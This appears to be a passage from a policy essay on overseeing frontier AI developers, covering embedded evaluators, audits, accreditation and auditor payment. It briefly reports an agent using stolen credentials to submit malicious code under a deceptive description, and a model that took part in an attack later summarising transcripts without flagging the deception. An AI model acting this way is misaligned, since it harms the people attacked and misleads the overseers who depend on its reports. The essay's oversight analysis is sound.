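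Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but objects that the scheme gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. A narrow scope can leave out more than redaction does. According to the opening of the Hugging Face investigation, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions except where noted. But OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to 7–13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June and the company's response. The investigators spent six days on site and couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

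Because time was so short, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* relied on OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. When readers discussed this problem under the LessWrong copy of the report, one quoted a footnote about an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The model that summarised the transcript failed to make clear that this was deceptive. An assessor should be free to use another company's model as a second reader, and should check a sample of the summaries by hand.

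METR's later investigation of Anthropic's four incidents has broader terms. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period and interview staff, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

Giving an evaluator broad access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR on the central finding. A second assessor with access to the redacted evidence could at least say whether it supports the conclusion.

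Anthropic has compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't make them leave. The assessors at both AI companies are there by agreement, which gives them a reason to avoid upsetting their host. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at GovAI and elsewhere, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months are a start, but neither is continuous.

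### Mandatory audits and accreditation

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike an embedded assessor, the auditor won't need the developer's consent.

An annual visit can miss a problem that develops quickly. OpenAI's problem grew from one note to a break-in in 60 days, and an auditor visiting on a random day of the year would have had about a 16% chance of arriving in that period. Auditors could partly make up for this by choosing past alerts at random and tracing who saw each one, who decided what to do and why. They would learn more from reviewing ten alerts that included the one from 27 June than from reading the company's incident policy.

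Someone also has to check whether the auditors and evaluators are competent. Anthropic's partner was an outside specialist, yet its misconfiguration exposed real companies to attack. Laboratories that test food, water or building materials have long had a system for checking competence. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, an accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, methods, equipment and records, and returns periodically. The laboratory must manage threats to its impartiality and estimate the uncertainty in its measurements. It also takes part in comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same sample.

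AI evaluators could copy those comparisons. An accreditation body could give five evaluators a model that its developers had trained to cheat on 5% of tasks, and check which of them report a rate close to 5%. It could also hide a route to the internet in a test environment and fail any evaluator who starts the run without finding it. A test of agents may be out of date in a year, whereas methods for measuring lead in water stay useful for decades, so accreditation would work better for lasting skills, such as isolation, record-keeping and human validation, than for particular benchmarks. Accreditation also does little to show whether an honest laboratory received the right sample, which in AI means the right model and the complete logs.

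### Who should pay the auditor

Most companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, and there is a reasonable case for AI developers doing the same. The developer creates the risk, so it seems fair that the developer should pay rather than the taxpayer. The cost can be high. By one reader's account of the METR report, the model use for six days of work on the Hugging Face incident would have cost about $400,000 at public prices. OpenAI provided it free. A small nonprofit couldn't easily afford many such investigations.

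A company may hire whichever evaluator is least likely to find fault. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, they randomly assigned auditors to about half, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed the assignment, payment and checks together, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered.

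METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment for these assessments. But critics on LessWrong pointed out that it still depends on OpenAI for access, free use of models and an invitation to the next investigation. An evaluator that loses access to a leading developer may have little left to evaluate, so this dependence could influence it as much as a fee would.

A state could adapt the Gujarat arrangement by charging developers a fee, choosing the auditor itself and setting the terms of access in law. Random assignment would be difficult at first because so few organisations can do the audits, and METR already has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Repeat checks would be easier to introduce. A second team could redo a tenth of each audit from the same logs, without knowing the first team's conclusions.
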